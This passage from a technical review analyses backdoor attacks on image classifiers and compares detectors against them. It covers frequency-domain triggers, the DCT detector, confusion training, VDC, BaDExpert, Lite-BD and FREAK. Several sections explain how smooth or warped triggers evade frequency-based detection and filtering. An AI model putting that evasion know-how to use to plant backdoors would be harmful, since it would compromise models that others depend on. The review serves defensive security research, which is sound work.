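The smooth trigger also defeated a defence that inspects models instead of images. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of small models, half of them clean and half with backdoors. They then trained a meta-classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs for ten specially designed inputs. Given a new model, the meta-classifier scores how likely that model is to have a backdoor.

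On CIFAR-10, this method had an AUROC of about 0.92 for models with patch triggers and 0.95 for models with blended ones. It also did well on trigger shapes it wasn't trained on, such as a heart or an apple, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.98. But Xu and colleagues filled all these shapes with random pixel values, as they had the training triggers. Such patterns are rich in high frequencies, so these results don't show whether the method could handle a trigger that lacks high frequencies.

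When Zeng and colleagues tried the method on models with their smooth trigger, the AUROC was 0.0776, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. A randomly chosen backdoored model received a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one in fewer than 8% of cases. The meta-classifier therefore separated the two groups quite well but scored the clean models as more suspicious.

Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 1 − 0.0776 = 0.9224. A defender couldn't simply do this, because it would also reduce the AUROC for ordinary triggers from above 0.9 to below 0.1. A defender might instead flag models whose scores are unusually high or low compared with those of known clean models. This could catch both kinds of backdoor if the scores of clean models fall in between, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test it.

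The paper also doesn't explain the reversal. The meta-classifier may have learned that backdoored models react strongly to noisy inputs, and a smooth trigger may make a model react less strongly than usual. The backdoored and clean models could also have differed in another way, such as training time. The paper doesn't report how many models the test included. If it included only a few, an extreme value could be partly due to chance.

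The researchers then added smooth triggers to the meta-classifier's training, which raised the AUROC to 0.694. This is better than guessing but well below the values for ordinary triggers. Accuracy was only 42.85%, which is worse than guessing if half of the models were clean. A badly placed threshold could explain why accuracy was so low despite the better AUROC.

### A later re-test with a movable threshold

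Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, retested the DCT detector against the smooth trigger, which they call the low-frequency attack. They wanted to compare the detector with their own method, TeCo, which measures how a model's predictions change as an image deteriorates. They followed the published code and used the same five manipulations, but gave the detector a larger network.

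The attack remained effective, with an ASR of 94.7% to 99.9% across four datasets and two types of network. As before, 10% of the training images were poisoned. The researchers did not test it on 224-pixel images because the computation was infeasible, which suggests that searching for a smooth trigger takes a lot of computation for large images.

The detector has what Liu and colleagues call an original mode, in which it chooses between "clean" and "backdoored" without an adjustable threshold. The table compares its results in this mode with the AUROC for attacks on a PreActResNet18 network. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet contains 64×64-pixel images from 200 classes.

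| Dataset | Detection rate, original mode (%) | FPR, original mode (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.41 | 3.1 | 0.886 |
| GTSRB | 82.01 | 5.7 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.47 | 3.8 | 0.837 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 54.80 | 1.6 | 0.920 |

The detector missed almost half of the triggered images on three of the four datasets, but it ranked most of them as more suspicious than most clean ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack evades the detector in its original mode, but that the detector performs well with a suitable threshold.

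A lower threshold can recover some of the missed images, but it doesn't bring detection up to the level reached on ordinary triggers, such as the AUROC of 0.989 for BadNets on CIFAR-10. With the best threshold for this attack on CIFAR-10, the detection rate rose from 54% to 71%, but the FPR rose from 3% to 10%. In a set of 50,000 images with a 1% poison rate, such a detector would flag about 355 poisoned images and 4,950 clean ones. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold using examples of the attack, which a defender usually doesn't have.

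The detector did considerably better on GTSRB than in the original study, where it caught 55.31% of images with the smooth trigger. The larger network may be one reason. The triggers probably also differed, since each search can produce a different pattern. Liu and colleagues' other results support this second explanation. When the attack targeted MobileViT-xs, a different type of network, the AUROC fell from 0.886 to 0.834 on CIFAR-10 but rose from 0.837 to 0.914 on CIFAR-100. The DCT detector never uses the attacked model, and its AUROC for BadNets and Blend was identical for both networks, so the change must come from the triggered images. The detection rate for one smooth trigger therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

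The WaNet attack slightly warps the image instead of adding a pattern. The detector flagged 3.74% of triggered CIFAR-10 images in its original mode, little more than the 3.1% of clean images. The AUROC was only 0.566, so moving the threshold would hardly help. Researchers have continued to develop triggers that look normal in both their pixels and their spectrum. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the frequency detector flagged fewer than 2% of images with one such trigger.

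## Re-tests by other research groups

In three papers from 2022 and 2023, researchers compare a new defence of their own with older ones, including the DCT detector. Overlapping teams from Princeton University wrote two of the papers, so those two aren't fully independent of each other. In all three, the new method performs better than the DCT detector. The results may still be right, but the researchers had more reason to get good results from their own method than from a competing one.

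In re-tests by other groups, the detector did very well against some triggers and failed almost completely against others, whereas Zeng and colleagues had reported an average detection rate of 98.5%.

### Three rival methods

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced confusion training. This method trains a model on the suspect data together with a small set of clean images, which get new, random wrong labels at every step. The wrong labels have a large weight, so the model fails to learn what ordinary objects look like, but it can still learn to associate the trigger with the target label. An image is suspect if the trained model still predicts the label it has in the dataset.

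They tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB. For each attack, they tried to find the lowest poison rate that still gave a high attack success rate. For most attacks on CIFAR-10, this was 0.3%, or 150 of the 50,000 training images.

*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a "versatile data cleanser" that checks whether each image matches its label. A language model that can process images answers questions about each one, such as whether the object in an image labelled "airplane" can fly. VDC flags the image if fewer than half of the answers fit the label. The researchers tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-100 and ImageNet-Dog, a selection of ten dog breeds, with poison rates of 9% to 10%. They repeated the tests on the first two datasets at about 1%.

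In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) screen the images that reach a deployed model. They briefly train a copy of the suspect model on mislabelled clean images, which removes much of its ability to do its normal task but leaves the backdoor intact. If the copy and the original still give an image the same label, the image probably contains a trigger. A second copy, trained on correct labels to weaken the backdoor, makes the decision more reliable. They tested the method against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on GTSRB.

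For CIFAR-10, all three teams used the pretrained DCT detector that Zeng and colleagues released. The Princeton teams apparently used it for GTSRB too. For the two ImageNet subsets, Zhu and colleagues trained their own six-layer network.

### Detection rates and false positives

The table gives the DCT detector's results in the first two papers as percentages. "CT" marks the results from the confusion training paper.

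| Attack | CT, CIFAR-10 | CT, GTSRB | VDC, CIFAR-10 | VDC, ImageNet-100 | VDC, ImageNet-Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 89.0 | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Blend | 90.7 | 93.6 | 82.8 | 1.3 | 50.0 |
| ISSBA | 80.3 | – | 85.8 | 3.4 | 61.9 |
| SIG | 41.0 | 63.5 | 48.1 | 1.7 | 44.0 |
| WaNet | 6.1 | 33.9 | 40.0 | 0.04 | 36.5 |
| Clean-label patches | 100 | – | – | – | – |
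| Dynamic | 99.3 | 84.8 | – | – | – |
| TaCT | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| Adap-Patch | 65.3 | 69.2 | – | – | – |
| Adap-Blend | 78.0 | 79.7 | – | – | – |
| Usual FPR | 0.8 | 34 | 11 to 21 | 1.6 | 45 |

ISSBA, which the VDC paper calls SSBA, hides a text string in each image as faint noise. The Dynamic attack uses a different pattern for each image.

The detection rates in the table are only informative alongside the false positive rates (FPR) in the last row. The detector caught an average of 62.1% of triggered images on ImageNet-Dog and 17.2% on ImageNet-100, but it also flagged 45.4% and 1.6% of the clean images, respectively. Subtracting the FPR leaves 16.7 percentage points for ImageNet-Dog and 15.6 for ImageNet-100, so on both datasets the detector was only slightly better than flagging the same number of images at random. On GTSRB, it flagged 33.9% of poisoned WaNet images and 34.4%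 of images in a clean training set.

Qi and colleagues call a detector successful against an attack if it catches more than 80% of the poisoned images. By this standard, the DCT detector succeeded against five of nine attacks on GTSRB. The standard doesn't count clean images flagged by mistake, so a program that flagged 85% of all images at random would probably have succeeded against all nine.

On ImageNet-100, the detector had much less training data than in the original tests. Zhu and colleagues gave every method that needs clean data a clean subset of 4%, which is about 2,000 images for ImageNet-100 and 320 for ImageNet-Dog. Zeng and colleagues had more than five times as many clean images for PubFig, whose images are the same size. They used a linear model, and their detector caught nearly every trigger. The poor ImageNet results may therefore be due to the small clean set or the choice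 of network as much as to the difficulty of the pictures, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

The share of poisoned images had almost no effect on detection, as one would expect from a method that examines each image separately. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found an average detection rate of 74.3% at a poison rate of 9% and 74.6% at 0.9%. The detection rate of D-BR, which depends on a model trained on the poisoned data, fell from 51.1% to 2.3%.

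### Faint stripes and gentle warps

The SIG attack adds regular stripes to an image. In the version that Zhu and colleagues used, the brightness in column *j* of an image *m* pixels wide changes by

$$v(j)=20\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 6\,j}{m}\right)$$

on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The stripes complete six full waves across the picture, whatever its size. Every pixel in a column changes by the same amount, so there is no added variation from top to bottom.

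Six full waves are 12 half-waves, so the stripes mainly affect DCT coefficients near *k*ₓ = 12 in the top row of the grid. In a 32-pixel image, *k*ₓ runs from 0 to 31, so this is a medium frequency, and about 99% of the stripes' energy is at 16 or below. This may be why the detector caught some of the striped CIFAR-10 images. In a 224-pixel image, *k*ₓ runs to 223, so the same stripes are among the lowest frequencies. The ImageNet-100 detector flagged striped images about as often as clean ones. If it worked at that size, the stripes would have given it almost nothing to detect.

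WaNet warps the image slightly. Each pixel takes its new value from a nearby point in the original, and the distance and direction to that point change gradually across the image. The point usually lies between pixels, so the software has to interpolate. Interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens rapid variation as a slight blur does, so a gentle warp tends to remove high-frequency content.

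The ImageNet-100 results fit this explanation. At the higher poison rate, the detector flagged two of the 4,950 warped images (0.04%). At its false positive rate on clean images, it would have flagged about 79. On CIFAR-10, it flagged warped images somewhat more often than clean ones, so the warp evidently leaves some trace in very small images, but the detector does not find it reliably.

### Attacks designed to evade other detectors

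TaCT, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are adaptive attacks, designed to evade defences that look for a separate cluster of activations. Besides the poisoned samples, the attacker adds cover images, which also carry a trigger but keep their correct labels. The model then can't learn to predict the target label from the trigger alone, and the activations of clean and poisoned images become harder to separate. In TaCT, the trigger works only on images from one chosen class.

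The DCT detector uses neither labels nor activations, so cover images can't interfere with it in this way. It caught every TaCT image on both datasets, while Activation Clustering caught none on CIFAR-10. It did worse against Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, which Qi and colleagues attribute to those attacks' less conspicuous triggers. Such triggers would be a problem for the detector with or without cover images.

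### Why the false positive rates disagree

Qi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both screened CIFAR-10 training images and report using the same pretrained detector. Qi and colleagues found a false positive rate of 0.8% when no images were poisoned. Zhu and colleagues found rates from 11.4% to 20.8% at the higher poison rate.

The 0.8% is probably too low, because the detector had apparently learned from the same clean images it was screening. Zeng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 detector on the full clean training set. The BaDExpert paper applies the released detector to test images and counts each rejected clean image as an error. Without an attack, screening reduced clean accuracy from 94.1% to 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.1% to 65.0% on GTSRB. The detector must therefore have rejected about 3.3% of the images that the model had classified correctly on CIFAR-10 and about 33.1%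 on GTSRB.

| Clean images flagged (%) | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | about 3.3 |
| GTSRB | 34.4 | about 33.1 |

Only CIFAR-10 shows a large gap between training and test images. One would expect this if the released detector had been trained on CIFAR-10 and the Princeton teams used it unchanged on traffic signs, but neither paper confirms this. If this explanation is correct, the GTSRB results are another transfer test, and the high FPR is unsurprising. That rate is still well below the 63% in the original transfer test from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, so the released detector or the teams' image preparation must have differed from those in that experiment.

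Familiar training images can't explain the high false positive rates (FPRs) in the VDC paper, because that team also screened training images. A looser threshold can't explain them either, because it would have raised the detection rate too, and the detector missed 11% of BadNets images in the VDC paper but none in the confusion training paper. The two papers may have used different patches, but that would not change the FPR on clean images.

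More likely, the two teams prepared images for the network differently. For example, they may have scaled pixel values differently or used different DCT conventions. Either would change the size of the coefficients, and a network trained on coefficients of one size can perform poorly on those of another. This too is an inference, since the papers don't describe these steps.

### False positives that depend on the attack

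In the confusion training paper, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.8% for WaNet and about 1% for most other attacks, although a fixed detector should flag the same share of clean images whichever trigger the attacker uses.

Cover images explain most of the variation in the false positive rate. They have correct labels, so Qi and colleagues count them as clean, and flagging one is a false positive. TaCT used cover images equal to 0.3% of the dataset. If the detector flagged all of them, as it did the poisoned ones, the false positive rate would rise from 0.8% to 1.1%, the reported figure.

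WaNet used many more. In its training set, 5% of the images were poisoned, 10% were cover images and 85% were ordinary. If *c* is the share of cover images that the detector flagged, then

$$\frac{0.85\times0.8\%+0.10\,c}{0.95}=10.8\%,$$

so *c* is about 96%. The same calculation for GTSRB gives 95%. The detector thus seems to have caught nearly all the harmless cover images while missing 94% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10.

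WaNet's design may explain this. Nguyen and Tran, who invented it, add random noise to the warp for the cover images so that the model learns to respond only to the exact warp the attacker chose. The noise moves neighbouring pixels in unrelated directions, which creates abrupt changes. If the team used this method, the cover images had strong high-frequency artifacts that the poisoned images lacked.

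The VDC paper mentions no cover images, but the FPR it reports on CIFAR-10 also changes with the attack. The table shows the FPR, in per cent, at both poison rates. The last column gives the FPR extrapolated to a poison rate of zero, using a straight line through the two values.

| Attack | FPR at 0.9% poisoned | FPR at 9% poisoned | Extended to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 21.51 | 18.71 | 21.8 |
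| Blend | 21.55 | 18.70 | 21.9 |
| SIG | 21.76 | 20.79 | 21.9 |
| ISSBA | 21.66 | 19.81 | 21.9 |
| WaNet | 21.72 | 20.61 | 21.8 |
| Trojan | 19.32 | 11.40 | 20.2 |

Five of the six lines meet at almost the same value. Clean images apparently became less suspicious as more triggered images were added around them, especially with easily detected triggers such as Trojan. The random choice of which images to poison can't cause a nine-point difference among more than 45,000 clean images.

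This pattern suggests that some step in the evaluation processed many images together. Some network layers, for example, can rescale their values using the average and spread of the current batch. Triggered images with strong high frequencies would then make the high frequencies in the batch's clean images look weaker. The paper doesn't mention such a step, and only its code could confirm it. On ImageNet-100, where the team trained its own detector, the FPR was the same for all six attacks.

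### An AUROC that stops at 75%

Xie and colleagues report a mean AUROC for the DCT detector of 73.1% on CIFAR-10 and 72.4% on GTSRB, compared with 99.0% and 100% for BaDExpert. The DCT detector's highest AUROC was 75.1% on CIFAR-10, against each of BadNets, Trojan, ISSBA and an attack that edits the model's weights.

The same paper also reports much better results for the detector. When the detector screened CIFAR-10 test images at its default threshold, the attack success rate of BadNets fell from 100% to 0%, so the detector must have caught essentially all the triggered images. It rejected only about 3% of clean ones. These two rates imply an AUROC of at least 96.7%, so the 75.1% can't have been measured on the same images.

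For the AUROC, the researchers used a validation set augmented with noise, following earlier work. This puts the DCT detector at a particular disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues had trained it with noisy copies as examples of backdoored images, so it learned to flag noise, which lowered its score in this test.

How many clean images did it flag? If the detector gave only a yes-or-no answer, the AUROC would be

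$$\frac{1+\text{detection rate}-\text{FPR}}{2}.$$

A detection rate of 100% and an AUROC of 75.1% imply that the detector also flagged about half of all clean images (an FPR of 49.8%), but only if its scores were in practice almost all at one extreme or the other. According to the paper's appendix, however, the score was the difference between the detector's two outputs, which should take many values.

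The ceiling is nearly the same on GTSRB, at 75.3%, although the detector rejects ten times as many ordinary clean images there. Both values could be explained if half of the augmented set consisted of noisy copies. If triggered images always score higher than ordinary clean ones but can't be told apart from noisy clean ones, the AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on either dataset, regardless of the threshold. The paper doesn't give the proportion of noisy images, so this is a guess. Separate results for images with and without added noise would show whether it is correct.

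### What happens after the flagged images are gone

A defender ultimately wants a model without a backdoor, so two of the teams also deleted the flagged images and trained a new model on the rest. The table shows Qi and colleagues' results for the DCT detector on CIFAR-10. The numbers of images are calculated from the poison rates and detection rates.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Detected (%) | Images left | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
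|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 150 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Blend | 150 | 90.7 | 14 | 93.5 | 33.7 |
| Adap-Blend | 150 | 78.0 | 33 | 84.8 | 20.5 |
| Adap-Patch | 150 | 65.3 | 52 | 100 | 98.5 |
| ISSBA | 1,000 | 80.3 | 197 | 100 | 0.8 |
| SIG | 1,000 | 41.0 | 590 | 80.2 | 67.3 |
| WaNet | 2,500 | 6.1 | about 2,350 | 93.9 | 86.3 |

Detecting nine in ten Blend images left only 14 poisoned samples, but these still produced a backdoor that worked a third of the time. Deleting two thirds of the Adap-Patch samples had almost no effect on that attack. The 197 remaining ISSBA images, however, had no noticeable effect. They made up only about 0.4% of the cleaned dataset, and Qi and colleagues note elsewhere that ISSBA stops working at poison rates below 1%.

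The outcome therefore depends on how many poisoned samples remain and how few the attack needs. If an attacker plants *M* samples and any number up to *L* is harmless, the detection rate has to be at least

$$1-\frac{L}{M}.$$

The VDC paper shows how much *M* matters. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of BadNets images at both poison rates. At 0.9%, about 49 of 450 poisoned images remained, and the ASR fell from 91.8% to 0.9%. At 9%, about 496 of 4,500 remained, and the ASR was still 75.7%. That high ASR is plausible, since 450 poisoned images were enough for a strong backdoor when no defence was used. If about 49 is the most that can remain without harm, the detector would need to catch 98.9% of the 4,500.

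When a detector screens images at a deployed model, every triggered image has to get past it separately, so a detector that misses one image in ten lets through at most one attack in ten. In tests by Xie and colleagues on CIFAR-10, screening cut the attack success rate (ASR) of Blend from 91.9% to 10.8%. The average ASR over 12 attacks fell from 97.2% to 13.0%, and only SIG and WaNet stayed above 20%. The DCT detector also cut the ASR of the attack that edits the model's weights from 99.9% to 0%.

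False positives lower accuracy much less when the detector screens training data than when it screens inputs to a deployed model. On GTSRB, deleting about a third of the clean training images lowered the accuracy of a model trained on the rest by 1.3 percentage points, from 97.0% to 95.7%. Rejecting a third of clean images at the deployed model lowered accuracy by 32 points.

### The detector's standing among its rivals

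The next table gives mean detection rates, with mean FPRs in brackets, both in per cent. SCAn and SPECTRE analyse activations with statistical methods. STRIP overlays other pictures on an image and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same.

| Detector | CT, CIFAR-10 | CT, GTSRB | VDC, CIFAR-10 | VDC, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT detector | 78.2 (1.8) | 80.5 (35.1) | 74.3 (18.3) | 17.2 (1.6) |
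| STRIP | 57.7 (10.0) | 50.8 (11.0) | 68.7 (10.5) | 82.4 (11.8) |
| SCAn | 69.7 (1.0) | 70.0 (1.2) | 95.5 (2.8) | 90.0 (1.8) |
| SPECTRE | 95.3 (5.6) | 48.3 (6.2) | 77.2 (22.3) | 45.6 (50.5) |
| Confusion training | 99.0 (1.4) | 98.9 (1.2) | 97.9 (0.5) | 80.7 (0.4) |
| VDC | – | – | 99.9 (2.8) | 99.9 (1.6) |

On CIFAR-10, the DCT detector did better than several methods that inspect a trained model. In the confusion training paper, it ranked third of eight by mean detection rate, though familiar clean images probably helped it. SPECTRE, which ranked second, also had help because the researchers set the number of images it removed according to the true poison rate. On the other datasets, the DCT detector either flagged too many clean images or missed most triggers.

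Confusion training is the strongest method in its own paper. With its default settings, it caught at least 94% of poisoned images in every main test on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 84% and 87% in two extra tests using attacks chosen to be hard for it. It did less well in a rival team's tests. On ImageNet-100, it caught none of the WaNet images, and at the lower poison rate it also missed all the SIG images, which reduced its average to 61.2%. This is a reason to be cautious about any method's results in the paper that introduces it, including those of Zeng and colleagues.

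VDC's near-perfect results come from tests that suit it. Zhu and colleagues relabelled the poisoned images in all six attacks, so every poisoned image had a wrong label for VDC to find. This included SIG, which is normally a clean-label attack and which Qi and colleagues used that way. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for clean-label attacks.

The newer methods also require more computation. Confusion training took 150 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10, about twice as long as an older method that trains a single model. By default it uses 2,000 clean images. With 250, it still caught most poisoned samples, but its false positive rate rose to as much as 21%. VDC uses six questions for each CIFAR-10 image, or 300,000 for the full training set. A trained DCT detector needs only one transform and one pass through a small network per image.

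Because VDC and the DCT detector detect different signs of poisoning, a defender could use both. VDC would catch a relabelled WaNet image from its label, and the DCT detector would catch a clean-label image with conspicuous patches. Neither is reliable against a clean-label attack with a smooth trigger, such as SIG in its original form. The DCT detector caught only 41% of SIG's CIFAR-10 images. Confusion training caught all of them in its designers' tests, but it requires training a model on the suspect data.

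## Tests that filter the image and watch the model

The DCT detector measures which frequencies an image contains, but it can't show whether a backdoored model responds to them. A trigger may leave a conspicuous high-frequency artifact that has no effect on the model's output, because the model learned another part of the pattern. Researchers can test this by changing an image's frequencies and checking whether the output changes.

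A simple linear model illustrates the difference. Suppose the model computes its score for the target label as

$$s=\sum_k w_k c_k,$$

where *c*ₖ is the image's DCT coefficient at frequency *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight that the model gives it. A spectrum shows only *c*ₖ. Removing frequency *k* from the image takes *w*ₖ*c*ₖ away from the score, so the effect is large only if the frequency is both strong in the image and important to the model. If *w*ₖ is zero, even a huge artifact at that frequency makes no difference.

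If removing a frequency band doesn't change the model's answer, the model may still be using that band, because a trigger can be redundant. Suppose a trigger adds 4 points to the target label's score in each of three bands, and 5 points are enough to win. Removing any one band leaves 8 points, so the answer stays the same. A changed answer can also mislead, because filtered images look different from the training images and the model may be making more mistakes of every kind. Applying the same filter to clean images is therefore an essential control.

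These tests all need a trained model, so they are not model-agnostic.

### Blurring every image

The simplest defence of this kind is to pass every image through a low-pass filter before the model classifies it. In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared several filters on four triggers: their own low-frequency trigger, a version of it that could use any part of the spectrum, a patch trigger, and FTrojan, which uses middle and high frequencies.

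The table gives some of their results in per cent. The unfiltered figures suggest that the images came from CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is for the model with the patch backdoor, and the last four columns give the ASR.

| Processing | Clean accuracy | Patch | FTrojan | Low-frequency | Full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.02 | 98.78 | 99.82 | 99.88 | 99.73 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 × 3 | 66.17 | 15.11 | 6.47 | 98.52 | 7.81 |
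| Gaussian blur, 5 × 5 | 39.81 | 6.88 | 3.25 | 97.27 | 3.59 |
| Wiener filter, 3 × 3 | 69.53 | 96.02 | 10.54 | 98.22 | 6.93 |
| BM3D denoising, weaker setting | 87.39 | 98.44 | 15.84 | 99.09 | 13.58 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 88.98 | 97.85 | 9.36 | 89.75 | 9.54 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 78.84 | 92.59 | 8.58 | 75.93 | 8.54 |

The 3 × 3 blur nearly disabled the patch trigger, but it also raised the model's error rate on clean images from one in twelve to about one in three. If 1% of 10,000 incoming images carried the patch, blurring would prevent about 84 successful attacks and add about 2,560 errors on clean images. This is rarely worthwhile unless a successful attack is far more harmful than an ordinary mistake.

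General damage to the images doesn't explain why the blur stopped the patch, because the Wiener filter reduced clean accuracy almost as much and the patch still worked 96% of the time. A Wiener filter smooths high-contrast areas less than uniform ones, so it probably left the patch fairly sharp. A Gaussian blur smooths every area equally. With the common weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ in each direction, it leaves a white 3 × 3 square on a black background at full brightness only in the centre, and the corners fall to 56%.

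The patch also survived JPEG compression and BM3D, a method that removes noise by comparing similar parts of an image. Both discard some fine detail, so the model evidently didn't depend on the patch's finest detail, even though patches leave obvious high-frequency artifacts. For FTrojan, by contrast, mild JPEG compression cut the ASR from 99.8% to 9.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only about three points.

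The last two columns give the most informative comparison, because Qiao and colleagues used the same attack settings for both triggers and changed only the range of frequencies available. After the 3 × 3 blur, the ASR was 98.52% for the low-frequency trigger and 7.81% for the full-spectrum one. This is good evidence that a backdoored model can rely on low frequencies alone, and that such a trigger withstands low-pass filtering.

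Qiao and colleagues conclude that frequency inspection is ineffective against this trigger, but they base this on pictures of average spectra for 10,000 randomly chosen images and didn't run a trained detector. This is weaker evidence than a detector test would be, because average spectra can look alike even when a classifier can separate individual images. Whether the DCT detector would catch this trigger is an open question.

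A defender might recover some clean accuracy by training the model on blurred images. The comparison filtered only test images, so it doesn't show how much this would help. The model might also learn the blurred version of the trigger during this training.

### Removing one band at a time

A low-pass filter removes all high frequencies, whether or not they matter to the backdoor. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) proposed a defence that removes narrower bands and uses the model's predicted labels to decide which one to leave out. It needs only these labels, so it also works for a model that the defender can use but not inspect.

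It removes bands only as a second stage. In the first stage, the defender shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it again with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible fine detail. If the model's label changes, Lite-BD takes this as a sign that it has broken a trigger and keeps the new image. If the label stays the same, the second stage begins:

1. A Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT, breaks each colour channel into waves.
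2. Lite-BD divides the frequencies into concentric rings of equal width, from slow variation at the centre to rapid variation at the edge.
3. It makes one copy of the image for each ring, with that ring's frequencies removed, and asks the model to classify every copy.
4. If a copy gets a different label, Lite-BD uses that copy, after sharpening its edges. If several do, it prefers the one that lacks the higher frequencies, since removing those does less damage to the content.
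5. If no copy changes the label, Lite-BD treats the original image as clean.

Miah and Bi tested each stage separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per attack. The table gives the ASR in per cent for most of these attacks. "Smooth trigger" is the optimized low-frequency trigger of Zeng and colleagues.

| Attack | No defence | Resizing only | Band removal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 4.0 | 98.2 | 1.7 |
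| Blend | 99.9 | 3.8 | 84.2 | 1.4 |
| WaNet | 100 | 6.6 | 98.2 | 4.3 |
| Trojan | 100 | 11.3 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Poison-Ink | 99.8 | 16.5 | 88.0 | 5.8 |
| SIG | 99.9 | 95.3 | 3.2 | 22.6 |
| Smooth trigger | 99.7 | 94.4 | 21.1 | 11.1 |

Removing one frequency band at a time hardly affected BadNets. A small patch spreads its energy over the whole spectrum, so the remaining bands were apparently enough to activate the backdoor. The patch's artifact in the highest band therefore helps detect the patch but isn't necessary for the attack. Lite-BD never removed all the high frequencies at once in this stage, so the result doesn't show that they are unimportant as a whole.

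The first stage comes closer to doing that. An image shrunk to half its width can't represent the upper half of the original frequencies, so the super-resolution network generates replacements for them. This cut the ASR of BadNets to 4%. But resizing also changes the shape and position of a small pattern, and Miah and Bi attribute the method's success mainly to triggers that rely on exact pixel positions. The experiment can't show whether the ASR fell because the original high frequencies were lost or because the pattern changed.

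Band removal worked best against SIG's stripes and the smooth trigger, the two triggers that survived resizing. In most images with these triggers, at least one band was necessary for the backdoor. The paper doesn't report which bands were necessary or how many, so the results don't show which frequencies the model used.

SIG's regular stripes concentrate nearly all their energy in a narrow frequency band, so removing that band removes the trigger, whether its frequency is high or low. This is a better explanation than Miah and Bi's description of the stripes as a high-frequency pattern. On Lite-BD's scale, which runs from 0 at the centre of the spectrum to 1 at its corner, SIG's usual six waves across a 32-pixel image are at only about 0.27.

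#### What the defence costs

In the main CIFAR-10 test, the version of Lite-BD with the better average results reduced the mean ASR over ten attacks from 99.9% to 7.2%. ZIP and SampDetox, two earlier defences that restore images with diffusion models, reduced it to 40.4% and 29.4%. Lite-BD took 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 1.70 for ZIP and 6.17 for SampDetox.

It did less well on the traffic signs in GTSRB, where the average ASR fell from 87.6% to 20.0% but BadNets still succeeded 54.4% of the time. ShrinkPad, an older defence that shrinks and pads the image, had a lower average ASR of 17.3%, but only because it ruined the images. With ShrinkPad, the models classified just 8.2% of clean signs correctly.

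The main and stage-by-stage tests also gave different results for some attacks. For the smooth trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR with both stages was 1.6% in the main test and 11.1% in the stage-by-stage test. For SIG, it was 35.6% and 22.6%. Sampling error for 1,000 images is about one percentage point, so these differences are too large for chance alone to explain. The random resizing or some other setting may have differed.

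Miah and Bi don't report a false positive rate, but the drop in clean accuracy gives a minimum. Lite-BD returns the original image unless the label changes, so every clean image whose label changes from right to wrong is a false positive. For the CIFAR-10 model with the BadNets backdoor, clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 86.5%, so Lite-BD must have changed the label of at least 8.5% of clean images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, average clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 73.4%.

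Breaking a trigger doesn't always restore the correct label, either. With both stages in the separate test, the SIG attack succeeded on 22.6% of triggered images, but the model classified only 48.4% correctly. It gave the other 29% a wrong label that wasn't the attacker's.

Miah and Bi call their framework "model-agnostic" because it worked with several types of network. In tests of five attacks on three further networks, the attack success rate after the defence ranged from 0.3% to 20.3%. But the framework still has to query the trained model about every image, often many times, so it can't replace a detector that screens a dataset before training.

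### Measuring the model's sensitivity

*Don't FREAK Out* (Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FREAK, a detector that estimates the effect of changing each frequency without filtering the image. It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how much a label's score would change if part of the input changed slightly. The defender therefore needs the model's weights, not just its outputs.

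A Fourier transform describes each wave by a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. For a row of *N* pixels, the brightness at position *x* is

$$g(x)=\frac1N\sum_k |F(k)|\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kx}{N}+\varphi(k)\right),$$

where |*F*(*k*)| is the magnitude and φ(*k*) the phase. If *s* is the score of the label that the model chose, its sensitivity to the magnitude at frequency *k* is

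$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial |F(k)|}=\frac1N\sum_x \frac{\partial s}{\partial g(x)}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kx}{N}+\varphi(k)\right).$$

The result is large when strengthening the wave already in the image would make the model more confident of its answer. In the linear example, this corresponds to the weight *w*ₖ, while a spectrum shows the coefficient *c*ₖ. A linear model's weights are the same for every image, so FREAK depends on a neural network's sensitivities changing with its input.

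The detector uses these sensitivities as follows:

1. For each image, it marks the 5,000 frequencies with the largest gradients. It then adds up the marks in small blocks, which gives a coarse map of where the most influential frequencies are.
2. It averages the marks over 32 clean images to obtain a reference map.
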